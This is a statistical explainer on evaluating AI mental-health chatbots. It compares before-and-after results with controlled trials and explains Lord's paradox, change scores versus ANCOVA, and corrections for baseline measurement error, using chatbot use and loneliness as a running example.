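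Hull and colleagues allowed for more improvement in some fortnights than in others, but assumed that this timing was the same in every class. With the figures in the example, such a model would estimate that each extra day of use benefited improvers by one point more than non-responders. In the real data, too, average use fell, from 248 minutes in the first two weeks to 94 minutes in weeks five and six, and the rapid improvers were people whose scores had dropped steeply at the start.

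The reported coefficients are also easy to misread. Within the improving class, each additional day of use went with a further fall of 0.14 points in depression score. The coefficient of 0.37 points per day is the difference between that class and the non-responders. More than half of that difference arose because heavier use among non-responders went with worse changes in depression.

Rapid improvers also reported a better working relationship with Ash, which Hull and colleagues treat as a predictor of improvement. Users rated this relationship at week two, when the rapid improvers' average depression and anxiety scores had already dropped below the clinical cut-off. They may have rated Ash highly because they felt better.

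### How much people improve in control arms

In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, in 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to use it for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points.

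In a before-and-after study of the Therabot arm alone, the whole 6.13-point improvement at four weeks would have looked like an effect of the chatbot, although people on the waiting list improved 43% as much. Dividing by the standard deviation of change scores gives a within-group effect of 1.0 and a between-group effect of just under 0.6. The comparison between Ash and psychotherapy does not account for this kind of difference.

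Control groups do not always improve. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT and a control group that only completed surveys. Participants were not in psychiatric treatment and did not need a minimum level of distress to enroll. Over three weeks, depression in the control group rose by 0.64 points, which was not statistically significant. Relative to the control group, depression fell by 2.67 points with ChatMind and 2.47 with ChatGPT.

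Without an entry cut-off, a sample's average score is much less likely to regress toward the mean, so it is unsurprising that this control arm did not improve. A before-and-after study would have slightly understated the benefit of both chatbots. However, the trial had only 147 participants, and more than a third of them did not complete the follow-up survey.

The trial most similar to the Ash study in its recruitment is much larger. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress. Half of the women received access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy. Over six months, access improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations relative to the control group. Depression scores on the PHQ-8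 were 1.6 points lower.

The control arm also improved a great deal. Angelucci and colleagues measured wellbeing and stress at baseline, so it is possible to work out how much these changed among control participants who answered each survey. Adding the estimated effect of the app shows roughly what a before-and-after study of women with access would have found:

| Outcome | Time since baseline | Change in the control arm | Effect of access | Approximate before-and-after change with access | Share due to access |
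|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, 0–100) | 1 month | +2.7 | +5.5 | +8.2 | 67% |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, 0–100) | 6 months | +7.0 | +4.6 | +11.6 | 40% |
| Stress (PSS-4, 0–16) | 1 month | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 39% |
| Stress (PSS-4, 0–16) | 6 months | −1.4 | −0.4 | −1.9 | 24% |

The estimated effect of access to the app was slightly smaller at six months than at one month, while the control group kept improving. Without a control group, researchers would have found that wellbeing was still rising after six months, and might have concluded that the app's benefit was growing.

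The entry cut-off explains little of the control arm's improvement. Women who completed the screening survey averaged 5.58 on a short distress questionnaire, and those who eventually took part averaged 6.60, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If the correlation between repeated measurements (r) is 0.6, regression to the mean after this selection would lower distress by about 0.14 standard deviations. Stress in the control arm had fallen by 0.35 standard deviations after one month and by nearly 0.6 after six.

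Some of the remaining improvement may have been due to the time of year or to women seeking help elsewhere. About 15% of the control arm had seen a therapist in the month before each survey. But the improvement would also be expected if women responded to the advertisements when they felt worse than usual. Ash recruited its users in much the same way, which is a reason to doubt that the target for their scores was as high as 13.

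Angelucci and colleagues also tested directly whether more use led to more improvement. After three months, they randomly chose half of the women with access to keep it for another three. These women used the app for 68 more minutes on average, a 39% increase, but at six months their mental health was no better than that of the women who had lost access. Their depression scores were 0.3 points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. Because the extra use came after the first three months, the result doesn't show whether early use matters.

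### What the trials imply about Ash

Depression scores among Ash users fell by 5.3 points over ten weeks. Ash's effect was about one point if its users would otherwise have improved as much as Therabot's waiting list did in eight weeks, and about six points if they would have changed like the control arm in the trial by Kuta and colleagues. The Therabot comparison is more relevant because both studies selected people with substantial symptoms, but people on Therabot's waiting list may have improved for reasons that did not apply to Ash users.

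The trials make it plausible that Ash helped. Relative to their control arms, the chatbots lowered depression scores by 1.6 to 3.7 points, including any placebo response. If Ash's effect was in the same range, it accounted for 30% to 70% of the fall at ten weeks. The before-and-after result is therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit but probably overstates its size.

A study without a control group can show what happened to users, but not whether the AI caused it. Hull and colleagues found that 97% of the people in their sample had at least one session in the first two weeks, and that 43% did so in weeks seven to ten. Nearly half of users showed little or no improvement. At ten weeks the average depression score was still 10.2, just above the study's entry cut-off. Whatever caused the changes, these findings can help a company decide whether its users need other kinds of help.

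### When a benefit appears only in comparison with a control arm

Before-and-after studies can also miss real benefits, if people would have got worse without the chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, the trial in which loneliness fell over the semester in both arms, provides an example. It randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions either to use the wellbeing app Flourish or to a control arm without it. Over six weeks the two arms changed as follows:

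| Outcome | Change with Flourish | Change in the control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | +1.50 |
| Positive feelings (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | +1.72 |
| Flourishing, a measure of meaning and engagement (8–56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | +0.96 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | −0.28 |

Mindfulness fell slightly among students with the app, so a before-and-after study would have found no benefit. But it fell much further in the control arm as the semester went on, which suggests that the app protected students from most of that decline. Loneliness fell by 0.48 points among students with the app, but it also fell two fifths as much in the control arm, so a before-and-after study would have overstated the benefit.

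The evidence for these benefits is modest. The p-values for mindfulness, flourishing and loneliness were between 0.03 and 0.05, and the trial tested many outcomes. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. About 28% of students did not complete the final survey, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. Even so, the trial shows that a stable average does not prove that a chatbot has no effect, especially when the study takes place during a stressful period.

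### The Camden hotspotting trial

A health care trial shows that a control arm can completely change how a before-and-after result is interpreted. The Camden Coalition, in New Jersey, ran a programme for patients with complex medical and social problems who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them after they went home, helped them manage their medicines and went with them to appointments. The approach became known as hotspotting because it directs help to the small number of people who use the most care.

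Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Hospital admissions in the programme arm were 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but they fell by a similar amount in the control arm. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of patients in the programme had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of those receiving usual care. Without a control arm, the fall in admissions would have made the programme look remarkably successful.

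The patients joined the trial while in hospital and after other recent admissions, when their use of hospital care was unusually high. Many would have needed less of it over the following months even without home visits.

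## Lord's paradox and the choice between change scores and ANCOVA

When people choose how much to use a chatbot, heavy users may start out lonelier than light users. Change scores and ANCOVA both account for this baseline gap, but they can give estimates of the effect of heavy use that differ in size, or even in whether the effect is helpful or harmful. Statisticians call this discrepancy Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967.

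Both methods are common. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* cites a review of change-score analyses in leading psychology journals, in which 77% of studies adjusted for the baseline score and 23% did not.

### Lord's two statisticians

Lord imagined a university that weighed its students in September and June to study the effects of its dining hall food. Men were heavier than women on average, and neither group's average weight changed over the year. One statistician compared the changes and found no evidence that the diet had affected men and women differently. The other used ANCOVA and found that men gained more weight than women who had started the year at the same weight. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints the story, in which Lord calls both conclusions "visibly correct".

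The same thing can happen with chatbot data. Suppose a company measures the loneliness of its heavy and light users twice. Both times, heavy users average 60 and light users average 50. In each group the standard deviation is 10 and the within-group slope, b, is 0.7, so someone who scores one point higher than another group member at baseline tends to score 0.7 points higher at follow-up. Neither group's average has changed, so change scores give an effect of zero. ANCOVA gives an effect of +3, meaning that heavy use makes people three points lonelier.

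The ANCOVA result comes from comparing heavy and light users who had the same baseline score. Within each group, scores regress toward that group's own average:

| Baseline score | Expected follow-up, light users | Expected follow-up, heavy users | Expected change, light users | Expected change, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| 55 | 53.5 | 56.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
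| 60 | 57.0 | 60.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

At every baseline score, heavy users end up three points lonelier than light users. Yet the average change is zero in both groups, because most heavy users start near 60 and most light users start near 50, where scores in their own group tend to change little on average. Pearl argues that the result seems paradoxical because people expect a difference that holds at every baseline score to hold overall. That would follow only if both groups had the same mix of baseline scores.

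### How far apart the two estimates are

The difference between the methods depends on just two numbers, the within-group slope (b) and the baseline gap (D). The change-score estimate is the heavy users' average change minus the light users' average change. Rearranging the four averages turns this into the gap at follow-up minus the gap at baseline. ANCOVA subtracts only the part of the baseline gap that the within-group slope predicts will remain:

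change-score estimate = follow-up gap − D

ANCOVA estimate = follow-up gap − b × D

Senn (2006), in *Change from baseline and analysis of covariance revisited*, gives both formulas. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

ANCOVA estimate = change-score estimate + (1 − b) × D

With a slope of 0.7 and a baseline gap of 10, the ANCOVA estimate is always 3 points higher than the change-score estimate. Suppose that heavy users' average falls from 60 to 58 while light users stay at 50. Change scores give an effect of −2, so heavy use seems to have made people less lonely. ANCOVA subtracts 7 from the follow-up gap of 8 and gives an effect of +1, a small harm. The two methods give effects in opposite directions whenever the change-score estimate is between −3 and 0.

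The two methods agree if the groups have the same average at baseline or if the slope is 1. Random assignment makes the baseline gap zero on average, so in a trial both methods estimate the same effect and differ mainly in precision. Even a modest gap can matter between self-selected groups. With a slope of 0.7, a baseline gap of 3.3 points would separate the two estimates by one point, as much as the whole effect in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. With a slope of 0.88, as in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, a one-point difference would require a gap of about 8 points. The choice of method therefore usually matters less in short studies with reliable questionnaires.

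*An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox* (Xiao, Higgins and Kasim, 2017) reanalysed 50 outcomes from 34 projects in English schools, using both change scores and adjustment for the earlier test. The two estimates diverged when the groups had started far apart, and sometimes had opposite signs. The baseline gap was more than 0.2 standard deviations in eight of the 50 outcomes.

### Adding the baseline to a change-score analysis

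Researchers sometimes try to combine the methods by analysing change scores and including the baseline score as a covariate. This gives exactly the same estimate as ANCOVA. The ANCOVA regression is:

Y1 = constant + effect × heavy use + b × Y0 + residual

Here heavy use is 1 for heavy users and 0 for light users. Subtracting Y0 from both sides gives:

Y1 − Y0 = constant + effect × heavy use + (b − 1) × Y0 + residual

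The left side is now the change score, but each person's residual is unchanged. Regression minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so the estimated effect is the same in both versions. In the running example, the effect is +3 either way, and only the coefficient on the baseline score changes, from 0.7 to −0.3. A paper that reports "change in loneliness, adjusted for baseline loneliness" has therefore used ANCOVA, even if it calls the analysis something else.

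The coefficient of −0.3 reflects regression to the mean and is not evidence that lonelier people benefit more from the chatbot.

### If the groups have always differed

Whether the change-score or the ANCOVA estimate is closer to the causal effect depends on how lonely heavy users would have been at follow-up if they had used the chatbot as little as light users did. The answer therefore depends on how the groups came to differ, and it cannot be determined from the formulas alone.

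Perhaps heavy users mostly live alone, and light users mostly live with others. Each person's loneliness varies from month to month, but the group averages stay near 60 and 50. Heavy users would then have averaged 60 at follow-up with or without heavy use, so heavy use has no effect and the change-score estimate is right.

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The diagram for this case has arrows from living alone to heavy use, to baseline loneliness, and to follow-up loneliness. There is no arrow from baseline loneliness to heavy use, because people did not choose heavy use in response to how they felt that month. Researchers want to know whether heavy use affects follow-up loneliness, and in this case it does not.

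Change scores give the right answer here because both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the exposure, an assumption called parallel trends. The groups can be very different, as long as whatever separates them adds the same number of points at both measurements. The assumption would fail if, for example, winter made people who live alone lonelier but barely affected everyone else.

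ANCOVA goes wrong because it matches people on their baseline scores, and the matched people are unusual for their groups. A heavy user who scores 55 is less lonely than most heavy users, and a light user who scores 55 is lonelier than most light users. By follow-up, each tends to move back toward their own group's average, the heavy user to 56.5 and the light user to 53.5. ANCOVA attributes this three-point difference to heavy use.

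In *Lord's Paradox*, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin argues that a scientist looking at Lord's original data would surely conclude that the students' weights were fluctuating and that neither group was gaining or losing weight.

### If loneliness led people to heavy use

Now suppose heavy and light users come from a single population and differ only because people who were lonelier at baseline were more likely to choose heavy use. The baseline gap of 10 points then comes from selection on a score that regresses toward a shared average. Without heavy use, the gap would have shrunk to 7 points by follow-up. Light users averaged 50 at follow-up, so heavy users would have averaged 57. They averaged 60, so heavy use made them 3 points lonelier, as ANCOVA estimates.

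Change scores miss this harm. Heavy users should have improved relative to light users, but the chatbot prevented the improvement, so it looks as if nothing happened.

The diagram for this case has arrows from baseline loneliness to heavy use and to follow-up loneliness, and another from heavy use to follow-up loneliness. Baseline loneliness is the only confounder, a variable that affects both the exposure and the outcome. The diagram therefore assumes no confounding given baseline, so people with the same baseline score and covariates would have had the same expected follow-up score if their AI use had been the same.

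ANCOVA also assumes that the regression has the right shape, usually a straight line, and that the baseline scores of heavy and light users overlap. *A Meta-learner for Heterogeneous Effects in Difference-in-Differences* (2025) points out that researchers can check the overlap in their data. They cannot check in the same way whether something else led people both to use the chatbot more and to become lonelier.

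The assumption is most credible when the baseline score itself determines who receives a treatment. SHINE, a Saturday school programme that Xiao and colleagues reanalysed, admitted pupils who scored below one cut-off on an earlier test, used pupils above a higher cut-off as the comparison group, and randomly assigned those in between. A chatbot company would create a similar situation if it offered a companion feature only to users who scored above 60 on a loneliness check-in.

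Users who decide for themselves do not follow such a rule, and may be responding to events, such as a break-up, that the baseline score does not fully capture.

Economists face the same ambiguity. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026), an analysis of a bank regulation, considers whether a lasting or a temporary difference between groups explains what happens when researchers adjust for earlier growth. It concludes that the available comparisons from earlier periods favor neither explanation.

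### If heavy use began before the baseline

Many users will have had a chatbot for months before a study begins. Suppose the two groups were equally lonely before anyone used it, with an average of 50. By the baseline survey, heavy use had made people 10 points lonelier, and it kept them at that level until follow-up. The averages are again 60 and 50 at both times, but the effect of heavy use on follow-up loneliness is now 10 points.

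Change scores still give zero, because all the harm had already happened by baseline. The diagram has arrows from heavy use to both baseline and follow-up loneliness, and from baseline to follow-up loneliness. Baseline loneliness is therefore a mediator, a variable through which an exposure has part of its effect. Seven of the 10 points pass through it, since people who have become lonely tend to remain so. ANCOVA removes those 7 points and gives 3, which is the direct effect.

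A simple comparison of follow-up scores would give the full 10 points. But it would be right only because the groups were equally lonely before they used the chatbot, which researchers cannot verify from two surveys of established users.

The ANCOVA estimate may still be useful to a company deciding what to recommend to current users. If the slope of 0.7 reflects how strongly loneliness persists by itself, heavy users who cut back at baseline would still have been 7 points lonelier than light users at follow-up. With continued heavy use, the gap stayed at 10 points, so cutting back would have reduced their loneliness by 3 points over the period, which is the ANCOVA estimate. Someone who wants to know what heavy use has done to these users needs the 10-point gap instead.

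### When neither method is right

Real users will rarely fit one of these accounts exactly. Some people who use a chatbot heavily have been lonely for years, while others turned to it after a bad week. In general, the effect is the actual gap at follow-up minus the gap that would have existed without heavy use. The table shows what the two methods get wrong when the actual gap is 10 points at both times and the slope is 0.7, so that change scores always give 0 and ANCOVA always gives +3:

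| Follow-up gap without heavy use | True effect | Change-score estimate | ANCOVA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | 2 too high | 5 too high |
| 10 | 0 | correct | 3 too high |
| 8.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 too low | 1.5 too high |
| 7 | +3 | 3 too low | correct |
| 4 | +6 | 6 too low | 3 too low |
| 0 | +10 | 10 too low | 7 too low |

A gap of 8.5 is plausible if the groups differed partly for lasting reasons and partly because of how people felt at baseline. The true effect then lies between the two estimates, a property called bracketing. But a gap of 4 is also possible if many heavy users had just been through a break-up and would have recovered faster than lonely people usually do, in which case both methods would understate the harm. If heavy users were already becoming lonelier for other reasons, the gap might have widened to 12, and both methods would fail to show a benefit.

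According to Senn, change scores are unbiased if, without the exposure, the gap between groups at follow-up would have equalled the baseline gap. ANCOVA is unbiased if that follow-up gap would have equalled the baseline gap multiplied by the regression slope. If the groups differ at baseline and the slope is not 1, the two conditions cannot both hold.

### Whether the data can settle the choice

Lord thought that no statistical procedure could reliably adjust for uncontrolled preexisting differences between groups. Xiao and colleagues recount that in a 1969 follow-up, Lord wrote that there was no general reason why the slope within groups should give the right adjustment for a difference between them. Lord was also wary of change scores, which make sense only if both measurements are of the same thing.

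Paul Holland and Donald Rubin agreed in the 1980s that the data could not settle the question, and they explained more precisely what was missing. Both of Lord's statisticians were right if they were only describing the students. To make a causal claim about the dining-hall diet, they needed to know what the students would have weighed on some other diet, which Lord's story doesn't include. Pearl quotes a later analysis by Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown that spells out the untestable assumption each statistician would need. The one who compared changes had to assume that each student's June weight on another diet would have equaled their September weight, while the one who used ANCOVA had to assume that it would have been a linear function of their September weight.

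Pearl is more optimistic that researchers can decide whether to adjust for the baseline. They still have to make causal assumptions, but a diagram of what affects what is often enough. In Lord's story, a student's sex affects weight in September, so September weight is a mediator. Pearl concludes that both statisticians were right, because ANCOVA estimated the direct effect of sex and change scores estimated its total effect on weight gain.

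By Pearl's formula, the total effect of heavy use on the change score is zero in the chatbot data. Heavy use adds 3 points directly and 7 through baseline loneliness, but the change score subtracts the 10 points that heavy use had already added to the baseline. The total effect on loneliness at follow-up is 10 points, so change scores can estimate a "total effect" without capturing all the harm.

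In Wainer and Brown's simplified version of Lord's story, students choose between two dining rooms, and heavier students tend to choose one of them. Pearl treats initial weight here as a confounder and concludes that only ANCOVA is right, provided there are no unobserved confounders. He adds that "no assumption whatsoever" could justify the conclusion from change scores.

That is too strong as a general rule. If a lasting characteristic such as living alone affects both chatbot use and loneliness, parallel trends can justify change scores even when nobody has measured the characteristic. An ordinary causal diagram cannot show whether the trends are parallel, because it shows that living alone affects loneliness at both times but not whether it adds the same number of points each time.

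### The case for ANCOVA

Senn prefers ANCOVA, and supports this with a deliberately unusual trial design for a blood pressure drug. The trial accepts only patients with a diastolic pressure of exactly 95 or 105 mmHg. It randomly assigns the drug to two thirds of the patients at 95 and one third of those at 105. The treated group therefore starts with an average of 98.3 mmHg and the control group with 101.7 mmHg.

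Among patients who started at the same pressure, the comparison is a fair randomised experiment. The ANCOVA estimate is the average of the results at the two pressures, and it is unbiased. Change scores are biased. If the drug did nothing and the slope were 0.7, the baseline gap of 3.3 mmHg would shrink to 2.3, and change scores would make the drug seem to raise blood pressure by 1 mmHg. The example disproves some statisticians' claim that ANCOVA is valid only when groups have equal averages at baseline.

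Senn then looked for the opposite case, a way of assigning patients that would make change scores valid and ANCOVA invalid. Assigning them by their true blood pressure instead of the measured value would not work, because nobody knows the true value and it would change over time anyway. Assigning them by the average of their baseline and follow-up readings would require knowing the future. The best candidate was assignment by a permanent characteristic, such as giving one diet to men and another to women. But Senn doubted that the difference between the sexes would have stayed the same without the diets, or that such a comparison could reveal a diet's effect at all. Senn concluded that with unequal groups ANCOVA would often be biased and change scores almost certainly would be.

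This argument is persuasive for studies that researchers design, but less so for studies of chatbot users. People who live alone may well choose heavy use, though no researcher would assign it on that basis. Senn concedes that nature may easily create situations that a trialist cannot.

### The case for change scores

Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline*, agreed with Senn that researchers must use ANCOVA when they assign treatment at random or according to the baseline score, but judged change scores to be less biased for groups that existed before the study. In the paper's example, a nonrandomised study of depression prevention, the treatment appeared to have an effect when analysed with change scores but not with ANCOVA.

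*ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (2013) proves that ANCOVA is mathematically equivalent to a model of both measurements that assumes the groups do not differ at baseline. That assumption is reasonable if the groups came from one population, but hard to defend if one group consists largely of people who have been lonely for years.

Adjusting for baseline scores can mislead. In *When is baseline adjustment useful in analyses of change?*, Glymour and colleagues (2005) studied 5,726 older Americans to test whether schooling affects how cognitive test scores change with age. Adjusting for the baseline score substantially increased the estimated effect of schooling. They used causal diagrams to show that in many plausible situations this adjustment creates a spurious association between education and cognitive change. This can happen if people's abilities had begun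 to change before the baseline test, or if the test is unreliable.

The review *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* explains how unreliable tests contribute to Lord's paradox. When people with more and less schooling have the same baseline score, often errors have lowered the scores of the more educated or raised those of the less educated. At the next test, each group tends to move back toward its own average, so the more educated seem to have aged better. The same problem arises when a study compares chatbot users who have the same baseline loneliness score but come from groups with different average levels of loneliness.

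Glymour and colleagues claimed only that change scores are sometimes unbiased when adjusted estimates are biased. Lydersen and Skovlund (2021), in *Do not adjust for the baseline value in observational studies*, go further, warning that adjusting for the baseline in an observational study will bias the result. That advice is too broad. If baseline loneliness is the only cause of heavy use that also affects later loneliness, leaving out the adjustment biases the result.

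Adding the baseline to a change-score analysis is not a safe compromise. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) notes that researchers commonly add the earlier outcome to analyses that rely on parallel trends. In many cases, this replaces the parallel trends assumption with a version of no confounding given baseline, which the researchers then need to defend.

### A simulation in which the true effect is known

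In *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023, revised January 2026), Tennant, Tomova and colleagues reject the idea that the two statisticians were simply answering different questions. They argue that both methods can estimate the same effect but tend to err in opposite directions.

A change in someone's score can be divided into three parts. One part follows from the person's baseline level, and another is random, including measurement error. The rest, called exogenous change, is the only part that an exposure at baseline can alter. A researcher would isolate it by subtracting the part of the follow-up score that the true baseline level predicts. Change scores subtract the whole baseline score, which is usually too much. ANCOVA subtracts too little when the baseline contains error, because error makes the estimated slope too shallow.

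Tennant and colleagues tested this by simulating Lord's story in 10,000 datasets of 1,000 students each. Male students were 12 kg heavier on average at both times. Each extra kilogram of true baseline weight added 0.5 kg at follow-up, so 6 kg of the follow-up difference passed through baseline weight. The other 6.0 kg was the direct effect of sex, which the researchers wanted to recover. They also ran a second version in which sex affected physical activity, and activity in turn affected weight at both times. The direct effect was again 6.0 kg:

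| Method | Baseline weight used | Estimate | Estimate when activity also affects weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change scores | true or measured | 0.0 kg | 0.0 kg |
| ANCOVA | true | 6.0 kg | 2.4 kg |
| ANCOVA | one measurement with error | 7.8 kg | 5.3 kg |
| ANCOVA | average of two measurements | 7.0 kg | 4.1 kg |

The estimates without physical activity follow from the identity. The change-score estimate is zero and the baseline gap is 12 kg, so the ANCOVA estimate is 12 × (1 − b). With the true slope of 0.5, this is 6.0 kg. Error in a single measurement lowers the slope to about 0.35, which gives 7.8 kg. Averaging two measurements raises it to about 0.41, which gives 7.0 kg. Change-score models that also adjusted for baseline gave the same results as ANCOVA in every case.

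When the simulation included physical activity, ANCOVA recovered only 2.4 kg of the true 6.0 kg effect, even with the true baseline weight. Its estimate from a single baseline measurement, 5.3 kg, was closer only because two errors happened to offset each other. G-computation, which models physical activity separately, recovered the full 6.0 kg from true baseline weights but gave 9.1 kg from a single measurement with error. Better handling of confounders therefore did not correct for measurement error in the baseline.

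The simulation shows that change scores can completely miss a large effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Tennant and colleagues built it so that sex affected baseline weight, which rules out parallel trends. They could have generated the same measured weights from two groups whose weights fluctuate around permanently different averages, with no further effect of sex during the year. Change scores would then have been right and ANCOVA wrong.

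Tennant and colleagues accept that change scores work if trends are parallel and the exposure had no effect before baseline. They argue that these conditions fail in most observational data, because usually either the exposure affects the baseline outcome or the baseline outcome affects the exposure. Both are plausible for chatbots, since months of use before baseline may change how lonely people are, and lonely people may seek chatbots out. This is a good reason to distrust a change-score estimate of zero, but it does not make the ANCOVA estimate correct, because lasting differences between users are also plausible.

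### Reporting both estimates

When researchers cannot defend one assumption over the other, they can report both results. *Beyond Mean Score Differences*, a study of home language and cognitive test scores in China, reports both and treats the difference between them as informative. In the running example, a company would report that the estimated effect of heavy use is zero if the groups would have stayed 10 points apart without it, and 3 points of added loneliness if the gap would have shrunk to 7.

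An earlier survey could help decide between these possibilities, and Van Breukelen recommends two baseline measurements and two control groups for this kind of study. If the groups have always differed, they should also have been about 10 points apart one interval before the baseline. If people chose heavy use because of their baseline scores, the earlier gap should have been about 7 points, because regression to the mean also works backwards in time. But the earlier gap would also have been smaller if heavy use had begun between the two surveys and made people lonelier, so the company would need to know when each person's heavy use started.

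## Measurement error in the baseline and how to correct for it

A noisy loneliness questionnaire can make heavy chatbot use look harmful in an ANCOVA even when it has no effect. When heavy users start out lonelier, ANCOVA adjusts for the difference by subtracting b × D from the gap at follow-up, where b is the within-group slope and D is the baseline gap. Error in the baseline scores makes b too small, so too little is subtracted and the remainder looks like an effect of use.

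Nine years before the paradox, Lord (1958) described this problem in the research report *Large-Sample Covariance Analysis When the Control Variable Is Fallible*. He explained that the usual analysis does not adjust adequately for initial differences between groups when the control variable contains error, and he gave a correction for large samples. A journal version followed (Lord, 1960).

### Why adjusting for a noisy baseline adjusts too little

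Suppose baseline loneliness scores within each group have a variance of 100, of which 70 comes from true levels and 30 from error, so the within-group reliability is 0.7. Suppose also that nobody's true loneliness changes. People who differ by one point in true loneliness at baseline then also differ by one point at follow-up, so the true slope is 1.

A regression slope is the covariance of the baseline and follow-up scores divided by the variance of the baseline scores. Errors in the first survey are unrelated to anything in the second, so they leave the covariance at 70. But they raise the variance from 70 to 100, which lowers the slope from 1 to 0.7:

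observed slope = true slope × within-group reliability

If heavy users average 60 in both surveys and light users average 50, an accurate adjustment would subtract the whole 10-point gap and find no effect. ANCOVA subtracts 7 points and finds 3 points of harm. In general:

false effect = true slope × (1 − within-group reliability) × D

In the simulation by Tennant and colleagues, ANCOVA overestimated the effect by 1.8 kg. The formula also gives this figure with a within-group reliability of about 0.70 (0.5 × 0.30 × 12 = 1.8).

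Baseline measurement error makes heavy use look harmful if lonelier people use the chatbot more, and helpful if the chatbot appeals mainly to sociable people. The bias can also reverse a real effect. In the example, if heavy use truly lowered loneliness by 1 point, ANCOVA would estimate that it raised loneliness by 2. *Bias for Treatment Effect by Measurement Error in Pretest in ANCOVA Analysis* derives a similar bias formula and also finds that positive effects can come out as negative.

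Random assignment removes the problem because it makes the expected baseline gap zero. Culpepper and Aguinis (2011) note in *Using Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA) With Fallible Covariates* that error in a covariate biases the estimate only when the groups' averages on it differ. Random error in the follow-up score makes estimates less precise but does not bias them.

### Dividing the slope by the reliability

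The basic correction is to divide b by the within-group reliability and then redo the adjustment. In the running example, b is 0.7 and the groups stay 10 points apart:

| Within-group reliability | Corrected slope | Estimated effect of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | +3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | +2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | +1.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0 |

The estimated effect from the same data can range from 3 points of harm to none, depending on the reliability of the baseline measure, which many studies do not report. With a reliability of 0.7, the corrected slope is 1 and the result matches the change-score estimate.

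The correction is limited if true levels are equally spread out in both surveys. The true slope then equals the correlation between true levels in the two surveys, which cannot exceed 1, so the reliability cannot be lower than the observed slope, b. The corrected estimate must therefore lie between the ANCOVA and change-score estimates. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, b was 0.88, so measurement error could create at most 0.12 points of false effect for each point of baseline gap.

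Researchers who do not know the reliability can calculate how low it would have to be for the estimated effect to disappear by dividing b × D by the follow-up gap. If heavy users' average had risen from 60 to 62 while light users stayed at 50, the reliability would have to be 7/12, or 0.58. That is below the minimum of 0.7, so measurement error alone could not explain the apparent harm.

Correcting for measurement error does not remove other kinds of bias. If the gap comes entirely from lasting differences, such as living alone, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected estimate would still show 2.2 points of harm that heavy use did not cause.

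### Which reliability to use

The formula uses the reliability within groups, which is lower than the reliability in the whole sample when the groups' averages differ. If the error variance is 30 and the within-group variance is 100, the within-group reliability is 0.70. Combining two groups of equal size with averages 10 points apart adds 25 to the variance, so the whole-sample reliability is 1 − 30/125, or 0.76. Dividing b by 0.76 instead of 0.70 would leave a false effect of 0.8 points.

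Many programs, however, need the whole-sample reliability of 0.76, because they calculate the error variance by multiplying one minus the reliability by the variance of the whole sample. Entering 0.70 would make them overcorrect and estimate a false benefit of 1.2 points.

Published reliabilities also depend on how much the people in the original study differed from one another. A scale with a reliability of 0.90 in a population with a standard deviation of 10 has an error variance of 10. Among users whose scores have a standard deviation of 7, the same error variance gives a reliability of 0.80. Borrowing the error variance from a published study is therefore usually safer than borrowing the reliability.

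Cronbach's alpha and a retest a few days later can give different reliability estimates because alpha counts the effect of a bad day as part of a person's true level, while the retest counts it as error. The better choice depends on why people use the chatbot. If they turn to it because of long-standing loneliness, a bad day at baseline is noise, and the retest estimate is more suitable. If the bad day itself led them to use it, researchers need to adjust for that day's mood as well, and alpha is closer to the right figure.

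A retest after a long interval is unsuitable for estimating reliability because it counts real changes in loneliness as error. The worst choice is the correlation between the study's baseline and follow-up scores. When the spread of scores is the same in both surveys, dividing the slope by that correlation always gives 1, so the "corrected" ANCOVA is a change-score analysis.

The table below uses published reliabilities to show how large the false effect could be for different questionnaires. It assumes a true slope of 0.8, roughly the one-year stability of loneliness, and a baseline gap of 10 points, with every scale converted to the units of the running example. It also treats the published figures as within-group reliabilities, which probably understates the false effects.

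| Measure | Published reliability | How researchers estimated it | False effect in ANCOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items (Russell) | 0.89–0.94 | alpha | 0.5–0.9 |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 3 items (Hughes and colleagues) | 0.72 | alpha | 2.2 |
| Single loneliness question (Mund and colleagues) | 0.71–0.82 | three surveys, two weeks apart | 1.4–2.3 |
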